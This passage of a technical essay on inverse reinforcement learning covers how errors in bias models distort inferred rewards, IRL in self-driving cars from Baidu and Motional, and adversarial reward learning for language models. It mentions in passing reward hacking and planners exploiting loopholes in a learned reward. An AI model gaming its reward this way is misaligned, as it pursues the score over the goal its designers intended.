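The calculation also assumes that whether drivers consider road A is unrelated to how much they dislike tolls. If people who hate tolls never look at toll roads, the drivers who did consider road A are unusually tolerant of tolls, and the figure of 3.4 minutes applies only to them.

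Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids containing lava to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. A wrong list of options typically didn't change the robot's best route. They also proved that the effects cancel on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. The worst cases arose when each list contained options missing from the other and the best option was only on the robot's list. The robot could then learn the opposite of the true reward. The toll road is a milder case, because the app's list includes everything the drivers considered.

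### What a specific model has going for it

A specific model has only a few unknown numbers, whereas Shah's network had to learn a whole planner from 8,000 complete policies. A specific model also keeps the exact planner, because stopping value iteration after five updates or changing its probabilities doesn't require a neural network. It therefore avoids the 11-point loss that Shah's network had in 2019.

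Shah and his co-authors thought their gain was small because their network was less reliable than exact planning. Chan and colleagues gave the observer an exact planner and the correct bias model to measure how much could be gained. Their main test used random worlds with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

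In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than treating errors as random noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a short horizon and heavy discounting, hurt the results less than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which reward he had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him and merged normally otherwise, which gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

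Random mistakes have the same effect in the three-road example. If a perfect driver takes road B, we learn only that the toll is worth more than five minutes, but the shares of 100 imperfect drivers on each road give a figure of 6.9. In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion made the reward easier to infer at some strength.

This is a reason to model biases, but not to trust any particular model of them. Only an observer who knows the bias quite precisely can get the extra information.

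### How a small error can mislead

In an essay that Shah included in his series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can be wrong about much more than one bias, including what a person can do, what they know and what they are planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an algorithm may infer that they like resetting passwords.

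One of their examples supports specific models. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work loses her 1 point, and the algorithm has to infer how many points finishing is worth to her. She puts it off until the last day, although a rational person would write the paper on day one or never. After six days, an algorithm that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less than 1 point to her. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the algorithm now attributes the whole sequence to noise. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to a value below 1 point.

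Preferences are harder to infer when people follow long-term plans. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An algorithm that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An algorithm that accounts for the plan could get all 100 right, but if small errors elsewhere in its model make it mispredict two days, the wrong explanation will fit the data better.

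Skalse and Abate (2024) prove theorems about this worry in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. They then ask whether an algorithm with a slightly wrong model of the person is guaranteed to infer a reward close to the true one.

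For the discount factor, the answer is no. If the assumed value differs from the person's at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, because of potential-based shaping, the kind of hint that cancels out along a route. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.99 and their reward includes a potential of 1,000 on one slip road. Turning onto it adds 990 to their reward, and leaving a step later subtracts 1,000, which discounting reduces to 990. These cancel, so the potential does not affect the person's behaviour.

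With a discount factor of 0.98, however, the penalty for leaving is discounted to only 980, so every visit is worth 10 points. With a potential of one million, each visit would be worth 10,000. An observer can't tell whether the person's reward contains such a potential, but a planner that uses 0.98 would choose very different routes with and without it. Any difference between the two discount factors can cause a large error if the potential is large enough.

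The same is true of errors about how the world works. If the reward is 100 for finding the old bridge open and −900 for finding it raised, the average reward is zero when the bridge is raised 10% of the time and −10 when it is raised 11% of the time. Larger rewards and penalties could make that difference arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can badly distort the inferred preferences. A noisy driver who values one road 0.01 points above another takes it 50.25% of the time, while a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

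In this theory, misjudging how noisy a person is does no harm because it only rescales the reward, so the toll is still worth 6.9 minutes. But the theory assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. In the 2019 experiment, the observer saw only one choice per square, which may be why assuming too little noise was so damaging there.

### Why other results look more hopeful

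Hong and colleagues studied much the same question and were more optimistic. They too prove a negative theorem, which says that when actions are continuous, some possible person always behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but has a reward far from the inferred one. However, that person has to be very strange, since the proof changes their behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data.

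Their positive theorem rules out such people and gives a bound:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the assumed and real behaviour.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The number *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere, by at least *c*, so it can't fall and then rise again. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch them to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can break this condition.

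Under these conditions, a better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward, but the limit can still be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With three actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula allows a divergence of up to 300. Assuming that the person picks among the three actions at random would give a divergence of at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

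Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three small grids, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, and small errors in the model produced only small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, where the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad.

They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled landings, then tried models ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the algorithm located the pad. This is one of the few tests based on real people's mistakes, but it is an easy one. The algorithm had only one number to infer, and every improvement to the model moved it straight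 towards the right answer, which gives more guidance than a researcher would have after picking the wrong kind of bias.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions:

- *Which rewards are possible.* Skalse and Abate's theorems about the discount factor and the world allow any reward at all, including a million points for one slip road. Hong and colleagues describe the reward with parameters and assume that only one setting fits the data best.
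- *What counts as a large error.* For the driver who is nearly indifferent between two roads, Hong and colleagues would call the difference between 0.01 and −0.01 tiny. Skalse and Abate would call it a complete reversal, since a planner that maximises the wrong one always takes the wrong road.
- *Which cases the guarantee covers.* Skalse and Abate want one that holds for every possible true reward. Hong and colleagues settle for an average over the data that one person might produce.

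Skalse and Abate have the better argument about the size of errors if a system will simply maximise what it learned. But the wrong road matters little to a driver who is almost indifferent and a lot to one who cares strongly but chooses carelessly. We can't distinguish these drivers just from how often they choose each road.

For route planning, which rewards are possible seems to matter more. A reward made up of minutes and tolls can't assign a million points to a slip road, so the worst examples are ruled out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. It would be excluded if, for example, drivers like the view and the reward has no term for views. A table with a separate number for every state and action wouldn't exclude it, but the negative results would still apply.

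### Drivers who are still learning, and drivers of mixed ability

Most bias models treat a person's mistakes as permanent, but a newcomer to the town may take road C for a week and then discover road B. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, but they don't test their results on people.

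Suppose first that the observer knows only that the newcomer's average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify good choices by assuming that the latest one is best. But no method can reliably recover how much the newcomer likes each road. If the newcomer settles on road B, the observer can infer that B is the best road, but not whether A is slightly worse or much worse.

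The observer can do better if the newcomer keeps making random mistakes, with probabilities that converge to the Boltzmann formula as they learn. The early trips then matter less and less, so the observer can gradually infer the rewards, up to a constant, from the share of trips on each road. This guarantee depends on the kind of learner, which the observer has to assume.

Data often come from several people of different ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle this without describing how each person goes wrong. They require only a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal performance, then keep the rewards that are consistent with every limit.

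Suppose two drivers dislike a toll equally. Road A takes 10 minutes and has the toll, and road B takes 15 minutes and has none. The first driver always takes road A, and we know this choice is at most two minutes worse than the best one, so the toll is at most as bad as 7 extra minutes of driving. The second always takes road B, and we know this choice is at most one minute worse than the best one, so the toll is at least as bad as 4 extra minutes. Together, the two drivers show that the toll is as bad as 4 to 7 extra minutes, and we can work this out without deciding which of them chose better.

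Kim and colleagues prove that the useful rewards can be identified from a varied enough group even if nobody in it is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a large error while their own method has almost none. Their experiments, in a grid world and on language models, agreed with the theory. But a limit is also an assumption, and it can be wrong. If the toll is really worth 2 minutes, the driver on road B loses 3 minutes a trip, and a declared limit of one minute would rule out the true value.

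### Choosing the form and fitting the strength

Researchers can also choose the form of a bias and estimate its strength from data. Evans and colleagues did this with impatience, as did the algorithm that handled Alice's procrastination. That algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, so if she had started on day one, it could have inferred that she had no such bias. Fitting the strength matters because, as Skalse and Abate note, estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary quite widely between studies.

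A recent example concerns attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver picks a few objects to think about and plans as if nothing else existed. Each set of objects *C* gets a score:

score(*C*) = the real value of the plan it leads to − the number of objects in it + a bias term.

The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the exponential of its score. A parked car on the far side of the road doesn't affect the plan, so it isn't worth a point of attention. The bias term covers habits, such as ignoring ice after years of driving in southern California, and the algorithm fits its weights to the driver's behaviour.

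Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid, with 125 trips each, and recovered some habits much better than others. A habit of ignoring traffic cones was easy to detect, but a habit of ignoring parked cars was harder because hitting one is penalized so heavily that drivers look out for them anyway. They then extended the method to real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, but still simulated the drivers whose habits they inferred. They also gave the algorithm the drivers' goals, so it had to infer only their habits, whereas IRL usually has to infer both.

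This evidence supports Shah's fourth claim fairly well. Assuming a known form of bias and fitting only its strength takes less data than learning a whole planner, and it keeps the planning exact. However, most of the support comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the right form because they had chosen it.

In the toll road example, the trips to the office are not enough to fit the model. They provide only two independent numbers, but there are three unknowns: how much drivers dislike a minute of travel, how much they dislike the toll, and what share of them considered road A. More of the same trips won't help. But suppose a large sign makes every driver consider the tunnel, and 55% of them take it. Then the toll must be worth 3.4 minutes to drivers, and half of them must have overlooked road A.

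If the assumed form is wrong, the same calculation still gives an answer. Suppose that every driver knew about road A, nobody minded the toll, and many took road B for its view of the river, so that 61% of drivers went through the tunnel. The app would fit all the data perfectly by estimating that 54% of drivers had overlooked road A and that the toll was worth 2.8 minutes. Its advice would be good at the tunnel, but it would send the same drivers the wrong way wherever the slower road had a view.

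## Where is inverse reinforcement learning in use, and why do most methods stay in papers?

A model can fit every recorded trip and still send drivers the wrong way, so a good result in a paper is weak evidence that a method is ready for the public. Tests of IRL fall into four levels:

- *Simulation.* The people and the world are both simulated, and the researchers know the true reward.
- *Recorded human data.* The behaviour is real, but the system's choices affect nobody.
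- *Supervised field trial.* The system acts in the real world for a limited time or with someone ready to step in.
- *Routine service.* Customers depend on the system every day, and someone maintains it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets a useful standard for the top level, production use. The evidence should document what the learning system controlled, how it reached production, its safeguards and fallbacks, and how the company measured its effects. No published account of the IRL systems described here meets that standard, though Google's live experiments with Maps users come closest.

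### Self-driving cars

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, has a self-driving system called Apollo, whose planner scores possible movements and picks the best. Engineers usually tune such scores by hand, and may need thousands of driving situations to judge one set of weights. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead learned a score for choosing the car's speed from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving:

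1. They took a moment from the recordings and generated random movements that the car could have made from the same position.
2. A small neural network scored the random movements and the expert's real one.
3. Training adjusted the network to give the expert's movement the higher score.

Random movements take little computation to generate, so a planner doesn't have to run after every training update. The method assumes only that expert movements rank near the top on average, not that every one is optimal.

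Fan and colleagues compared movements only within the same moment, because 100 km/h is normal on a motorway but dangerous outside a school. For comparison, they trained a second network to tell human movements from random ones across all situations. Neither approach led to a collision in more than 3,400 simulated cases. But forward *jerk* (how suddenly the acceleration changes) stayed within its limit with a probability of 97.8% under the first approach, compared with 71.2% under the second.

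Baidu then used the learned score to drive more than 25,000 miles on roads in under four months and reported good performance. It gave no figures for how often a person had to take over. It also published no comparison with a hand-tuned score, even in simulation, so the only support for the claim that IRL improved Apollo's driving is the company's own statement.

Motional, which tests self-driving cars in Las Vegas, has published more detail. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner called DriveIRL. It usually generates 50 to 150 possible movements, removes those that fail a rule-based safety check, and scores the rest with a network trained by IRL. Training uses the maximum-entropy formula from the example of three roads, with a list of movements in place of the roads. Because the list is short, the algorithm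 can add up all the terms in the formula directly.

Without the safety check, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route autonomously, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the check, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no takeovers of that kind. These drives are too short to show that the check helped, because at the earlier rate of two takeovers per 8.8 miles, about one in five 6.9-mile drives would have none.

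Three years later, Motional ran a much longer test. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, generated the list of movements by tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. (AlphaGo used the same technique to play Go.) They compared four planners on public roads:

| Planner | How it chooses a movement | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
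|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | IRL score | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | Safety check, then IRL score | 87.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Tree search alone | Hand-written reward | 115.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| TreeIRL | Tree search, then IRL score | 268.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 |

The last two rows show most directly what IRL adds. The figures imply 15 takeovers for each planner, but TreeIRL drove more than twice as far. The difference is probably too large to be luck, though it depends on the safety drivers' judgement about when to take over. Motional re-ran the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision even if the driver had not intervened.

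Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about 100 times safer than DriveIRL, but their takeover figures show a difference that large only for takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead. Across all takeovers, the difference is a factor of 12.5.

IRL also had a narrow role in this system. The planner controlled speed along a fixed lane and never decided when to change lanes. The tree search favoured movements according to a hand-written reward for speed, comfort and collisions, and the IRL score only chose among those movements. A takeover every 18 miles is too frequent for a taxi with nobody at the wheel, though a supervised trial can tolerate it. These figures are Motional's own and come from tests, not a passenger service.

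Much other work on driving is still at the first two levels. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists several IRL studies from 2022 to 2025 that used only simulators or recorded data.

### Robots, deliveries and health care

Researchers have used IRL on real robot arms in the laboratory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested Guided Cost Learning on one in 2016. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), Xu, Sun and colleagues taught an arm to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a bulb, using a newer method that also learns a reward from demonstrations but does so by searching for a suitable program. From as few as five demonstrations, a language model wrote a short program that estimates progress on the task, and an optimiser set the numbers in it. The same reward still worked after the researchers moved the objects, replaced them or changed the camera angle.

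The arm also received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the learned program only added hints. Xu and colleagues used potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and claim that this eliminates reward hacking. That is true only if the success signal is correct. They avoided ordinary IRL because it often needs features chosen in advance, strong assumptions about the demonstrator, or many demonstrations.

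Delivery routing looks like a natural use for IRL because drivers often ignore the planned route. According to *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022), they know about traffic jams and parking spaces that the planner leaves out. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) combines a route optimiser with parameters learned from drivers' past routes. It tests the result on delivery records from an Amazon research competition, which puts it on the second level.

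*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) cites papers on IRL for food-delivery and ride-hailing routes, but the citations don't show that any driver follows the results. The best candidate for routine use is Calibrated Route Finder, a system for routing trucks in Sweden, which *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) cites. Inverse optimisation is a close relative of IRL that infers the objective of an optimisation problem from the solutions people choose. The citation doesn't show that the Swedish system sets its weights this way or that hauliers rely on it, but if both are true, a relative of IRL is already in service.

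Hospitals have years of records of what doctors did, which is the kind of data IRL needs. But a reward inferred from those records describes the trade-offs doctors made, which may not have been best for their patients. Such a reward can help researchers study medical decisions, but this work stays on the second level until someone tests the resulting recommendations in a trial.

Other forms of reinforcement learning have been tested with patients. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses recent clinical trials of systems that decide, for example, when to send someone a health message by phone. Its framework uses a known reward, such as a biomarker that the system should raise, so these trials are not evidence that an inferred reward has guided anyone's care.

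### Is this worse than the average paper?

Shah's fifth claim was that methods for learning biases were about as likely to see near-term use as the average paper. He gave no figure for the average paper, and we can't get one from a list of deployments, because it leaves out the papers nobody used. A proper estimate would require defining use clearly, taking a random sample of papers, and following each for a fixed number of years.

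The number of methods that count as used could depend a lot on how long after publication one checks. Motional's cars use a formula from Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper, but the road test came 14 years later. It is also unclear whether the 2008 method should count as used, since later researchers replaced most of its algorithm.

None of the systems from Baidu, Motional or Google learns people's biases from data, which fits Shah's prediction. But this barely tests the comparison with other papers. A given paper has an 80% chance of going unused if one paper in five reaches use, and a 99% chance if one in a hundred does, so one unused paper is little evidence of which rate applies.

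### Checking a reward without the right answer

Outside simulation, a team has no true reward to compare with and has to rely on indirect checks.

The usual check is to predict behaviour that the algorithm didn't see in training, but a single score can mislead. In the example of the three roads, 60 of 100 drivers take road B. An app with the right reward would recommend B to everyone and match only 60% of them, so that score wouldn't be a sign of failure. An app with no reward, just an instruction to recommend B, would also match 60%. Predicting the share of drivers on each road is more informative, and it is better still to do this in a place where the answer can't be copied from the training data. In the 2019 experiment, the method that predicted actions best had learned a useless reward, even though the test moved the walls.

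Comparing two rewards number by number doesn't work either, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers but not the best policy. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure in 2020 that allows for this, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and turns it into a distance:

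distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent and 1 if they are opposites. It depends on which situations the researchers choose. For example, drivers might prefer road B because they dislike the toll or because they like the view. For a single choice between roads, the standard form is each road's reward minus the average for that choice. Over the three roads to the office, the distance between these two explanations is 0. If we add the tunnel and its free alternative and count all five roads equally, it rises to 0.37.

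A team that doesn't know the true reward can still use EPIC to compare rewards learned from two halves of its data. A large distance means at least one of them is wrong, but a small distance is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may contain the same mistake.

The remaining check is a live trial, which can reveal differences that simulation misses. In Motional's tests, DriveIRL and TreeIRL both had a collision rate of about 1% across 7,051 simulated scenarios, but on the road DriveIRL needed a takeover 12.5 times as often as TreeIRL.

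Live trials have to be large to establish much. In 268 miles, TreeIRL had no takeovers for cars that cut in ahead of it. But if an event never happens in *n* miles, by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*, which here is about one such takeover every 90 miles.

Online services can run far bigger experiments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) describes a system that bids for advertising space, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers compared it with the system it replaced in two trials, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion views of adverts. The gains were 0.17% and 0.16%, with confidence intervals that only just excluded zero. A company with 20 test cars could never detect improvements that small. The second trial took place after launch, so it also checked that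 the gain had lasted.

### Tuning and data

IRL is supposed to save engineers from tuning weights by hand, but much of that work moves to the training process. Phan-Minh and colleagues changed one part of DriveIRL at a time and tested each version in simulation:

- The human driver's path is rarely on DriveIRL's list of movements, so training normally uses the closest one on the list. When the researchers trained on the driver's exact path instead, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55.
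- When they let a possibly unsafe movement stand in for the driver's path, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.
- When they removed the feature that estimates the time until a collision, the rate rose to 5.5%.

The basic IRL formula was the same each time, but engineers had to find the settings that made it work, much as they would have had to find good reward weights.

Adversarial methods such as GAIL are harder to tune because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* lists weaknesses of this approach, including unstable training and mode collapse, in which the policy learns only one of several good ways to behave. The limitations of recent IRL driving studies also include sensitivity to tuning and heavy computation. Baidu, Motional and Google did not train their rewards against a policy in this way.

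Good recordings can still be misleading. Suppose a driver waiting at a red light starts to move when it turns green. A training example that begins two seconds earlier appears to show the driver setting off towards a red light for no reason. Tomov and colleagues found that training on longer movements caused problems of this kind, so they gave less weight to the later part of each movement.

Recordings also leave out rare events and anything the engineers remove. DriveIRL's training data excluded lane changes because Motional was mainly interested in following the car ahead. Near-collisions are rare in ordinary driving, so a network trained only on good drivers gets few examples of how to avoid them. Motional therefore added safety rules and tree search for cases where a mistake would be most serious.

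Even a complete record of what people did doesn't show why they did it. A delivery driver may leave the planned route because the next street has nowhere to park, or because he wants to buy lunch. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* notes that such changes can use more fuel or take longer. A company that infers a reward from them could train its planner to reproduce the lunch stops as well as the detours for parking.

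Villin and colleagues extended their guarantees to demonstrators who fall short of the assumed behaviour. The guarantees then include an extra error proportional to the shortfall, and more demonstrations from the same people don't remove it.

### New places and later years

Motional trained and tested its planners in Las Vegas, so its results don't show how well the score would work in a city with narrow streets or snow. The same problem occurs in robotics on a smaller scale. Xu and colleagues report that reward models trained on images often fail when a scene looks different but means the same thing, for example when it is seen from a new camera position.

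Demonstrations in more varied conditions would help, but they cost money. Villin and colleagues point out that a laboratory can cheaply change an object's weight or friction, and a driving simulator can change the state of the road. Each demonstration still takes a skilled person's time. Their algorithm therefore first tries every available environment in turn, then selects those where it estimates that further demonstrations would be most informative. This suits a laboratory better than a taxi company, which can't control the weather.

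Conditions also change after launch. Gazi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has done well in settings that allow plenty of practice, either in the real environment or in a faithful simulator, and that change little afterwards. A program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo had both advantages. Health apps usually lack them, because people delete an app that bothers them, and phones and habits change within a few years.

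A learned reward can become outdated without anyone noticing. Suppose a navigation app learns a separate adjustment for every road, and the adjustment for a motorway bridge reflects drivers' dislike of its £3 toll. If the city abolishes the toll, the app will keep steering people away from the bridge. Drivers who follow its advice then produce new records in which few people use the bridge, and retraining on those records may preserve the mistake.

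One way to break this loop is to show some drivers a different route at random and record how likely the app was to make each suggestion. The algorithm can then correct for the app's influence when it retrains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this kind of record-keeping as part of running a production system, along with monitoring, a retraining schedule and *shadow tests*, in which a new system makes decisions that nobody acts on.

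The reward also has to work with the rest of the system. Motional tried two programs for turning a planned movement into commands the car could follow. The slower, more thorough one made DriveIRL's ride smoother on the road. But when the planner used tree search, the car braked harshly every 5.2 miles with that program, compared with every 9.2 miles with the faster one. Tomov and colleagues suspect that the tree search planned several further increases in braking before the first one reached the wheels. Changing one component can therefore mean testing the whole car again, even if the reward stays the same.

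### Would copying do as well?

Imitation learning has many of the same data problems as IRL, but it doesn't require a planner during training or a validated reward. IRL therefore has to perform better to justify the extra work.

In Motional's simulations, a planner trained by imitation had a collision rate of about 5%, compared with 1% for DriveIRL and TreeIRL. But the imitation planner was a network designed to predict how traffic will move, and it had to produce a complete movement by itself, whereas DriveIRL only had to choose from a list of movements that engineers had designed to be drivable. The comparison doesn't show how well imitation would do with the same list.

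Motional's use of IRL is also close to imitation. The company trains its IRL network to pick the movement on the list that is nearest to what the human driver did. The network produces a score, so it can rank a new list, but no powerful planner optimises that score freely. A flaw in the score can only lead to another movement on the list, which may be one reason the method works on real roads.

The argument for learning a reward is strongest when a system will face choices its demonstrators never faced, but even then the learned reward may not help. Villin and colleagues point out that demonstrations from one environment reveal only part of the reward, so the learned reward carries over only to environments where behaviour depends on much the same part.

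### A check before choosing IRL

Suppose a delivery company has 50 vans and two years of recorded routes, and its drivers often ignore the planned route. The company is considering IRL to improve its route planner. Before committing, it should collect the following evidence, starting with the cheapest.

1. *The drivers know something that the planner doesn't.* Managers show drivers pairs of planned and actual routes and ask which was better and why. If most of the answers are about parking near the market before ten o'clock, one new rule may solve the problem. The answers also provide comparisons from which the company can learn a reward without IRL.

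2. *IRL does better where the company needs it.* The company trains each method without any data from one district, then tests it there as well as on unseen trips in familiar districts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Routes matched, familiar districts | Routes matched, new district |
|---|---|---|
| Current planner | 52% | 50% |
| Copying | 70% | 46% |
| Reward from comparisons | 60% | 57% |
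| IRL | 68% | 63% |

A company with these results has a reason to use IRL if it is expanding into new districts, but should copy its drivers if it is staying in its present ones. If it had tested only on familiar districts, it would have chosen copying in both cases.

3. *The reward is stable.* The company learns one reward from odd weeks and another from even weeks. If difficult parking is worth seven minutes of driving in one and three in the other, the data don't settle the question. The company should also change its assumptions, for instance by allowing that some drivers never consider the ring road, and see whether the recommended routes change.

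4. *The highest-scoring routes make sense.* A strong planner searches for the routes that the reward rates best, including on days with a closed road or twice the usual number of parcels. Drivers then look for anything absurd. A loophole that no driver would use won't appear in the records, but a planner may find it.

5. *The new routes help in a live trial.* After a shadow test, the company decides at random which vans use the new planner each day. If 5% of parcels now arrive late and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%, the standard formula calls for about 6,700 parcels in each group. With 100 parcels per van, that looks like three days' work. But one traffic jam can make a whole van late. If the correlation between parcels in the same van is 0.05, the company needs about six times as many, or 16 days.

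6. *Somebody will maintain it.* Retraining, monitoring and repeat trials cost money every year. If the trial cuts late parcels from 5% to 4%, the company avoids 50 late deliveries a day and can compare what they cost with the salaries of the people who look after the model. It should make the same calculation for the reward learned from comparisons, which may deliver most of the benefit with much less to maintain.

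## Can inverse reinforcement learning train language models?

Applying IRL to a delivery van or a robot arm requires a model of how its actions change the world, and errors in that model cause errors in the inferred reward. A language model's actions change only the text it is writing, so there is almost nothing to model. Demonstrations are also plentiful, since people have published huge numbers of proofs, bug fixes, stories and grant proposals. Many of these are much easier to collect than to score.

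### Text as a road map

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Text generation fits the Markov decision process like this:

- The *state* is the prompt plus the text so far.
- An *action* is the choice of the next token.
- The *transition* adds that token to the end of the text, with certainty.
- The *policy* is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token.

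As Zeng and colleagues point out, this environment is deterministic and shaped like a tree, since every token leads to a longer text and never back to an earlier one. Researchers therefore know exactly which text each choice leads to, but there are far too many possible texts to search. Meta's Llama 3 chooses from 128,000 tokens at each step, which gives about 16 billion possible texts of two tokens and more than 10⁵¹⁰ of a hundred tokens.

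The model being trained replaces the planner. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely, and because the model can already write, most of the answers it generates are at least sensible. The recent methods usually give one reward to the whole answer, which makes the problem resemble the single choice between three roads to the office.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive a learning rule for this setting. They start from the formula used in RLHF, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β). They then look for the reward that makes the experts' answers as probable as possible under that policy. The gradient is

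(1/β) × (average gradient of *r* on expert answers − average gradient of *r* on the model's answers).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the part in brackets is the experts' feature counts minus the model's, as in maximum entropy IRL. Each update raises the reward for the experts' text and lowers it for the model's.

The simpler option is to train the model to copy the answers, which is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). But reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and most reference answers come without any working. Making an expert's answer more likely with SFT would then require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical. With a reward, the model can write its own working, and only the answer needs to be scored.

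### The adversarial loop

Most of the recent methods adapt GAIL, which trains a policy against a network that tries to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. That second network is now often a language model too, called a judge, critic or discriminator. One round goes as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers, each with its own working.
2. A program removes the working and mixes the answers with reference answers to the same prompts.
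3. The judge estimates the probability that each answer is a reference, and training corrects it when it is wrong.
4. That probability becomes the answer's reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better answers to each prompt more likely. If four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.3, so only the last one gains.

As the model improves, the old differences between its outputs and the reference samples disappear, and the judge has to rely on new ones. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) hope that this works as a curriculum, in which the judge first uses length and formatting, and only deeper differences remain once the model has matched those.

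A perfect judge would give an answer the score

*D* = ρ / (ρ + π),

where ρ is how often the references contain such an answer and π is how often the model writes one. Suppose 30% of human stories open with dialogue. If the model does this 10% of the time, such an opening scores 0.75 and training encourages it. If the model overdoes it and reaches 60%, the score falls to 0.33. The loop therefore discourages a model from repeating one successful trick, which a fixed reward does not.

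### From copying text to learning to reason

Researchers were applying IRL to small text generators in 2018. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied it to larger language models. Their offline methods learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, without generating new text during training. Zeng and colleagues, who include Wulfmeier, report that these methods produced both a reward and a policy, and that they kept the model's answers varied while it performed well.

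In 2025 two groups trained the judge and the model together. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) trains a student model to imitate a proprietary teacher model when only the teacher's text is available (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*). According to *SODA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, GAD's warm-up consists of one pass of SFT for the student and Bradley–Terry training for the discriminator, which acts as the judge. Ye and colleagues report that the student's performance rivalled the teacher's.

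Cai and colleagues developed Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) to teach a model reasoning from experts' answers alone. One language model both writes answers and acts as the critic that judges them. The team found that a critic that saw one answer at a time was unstable, because once the model's answers were nearly as good as the experts', the critic could only guess and its rewards became noise. RARO's critic instead compares an expert's answer with the model's and can declare a tie, which earns both roles a fixed reward. The critic also trains on old answers so that it doesn't forget the tricks the model used earlier.

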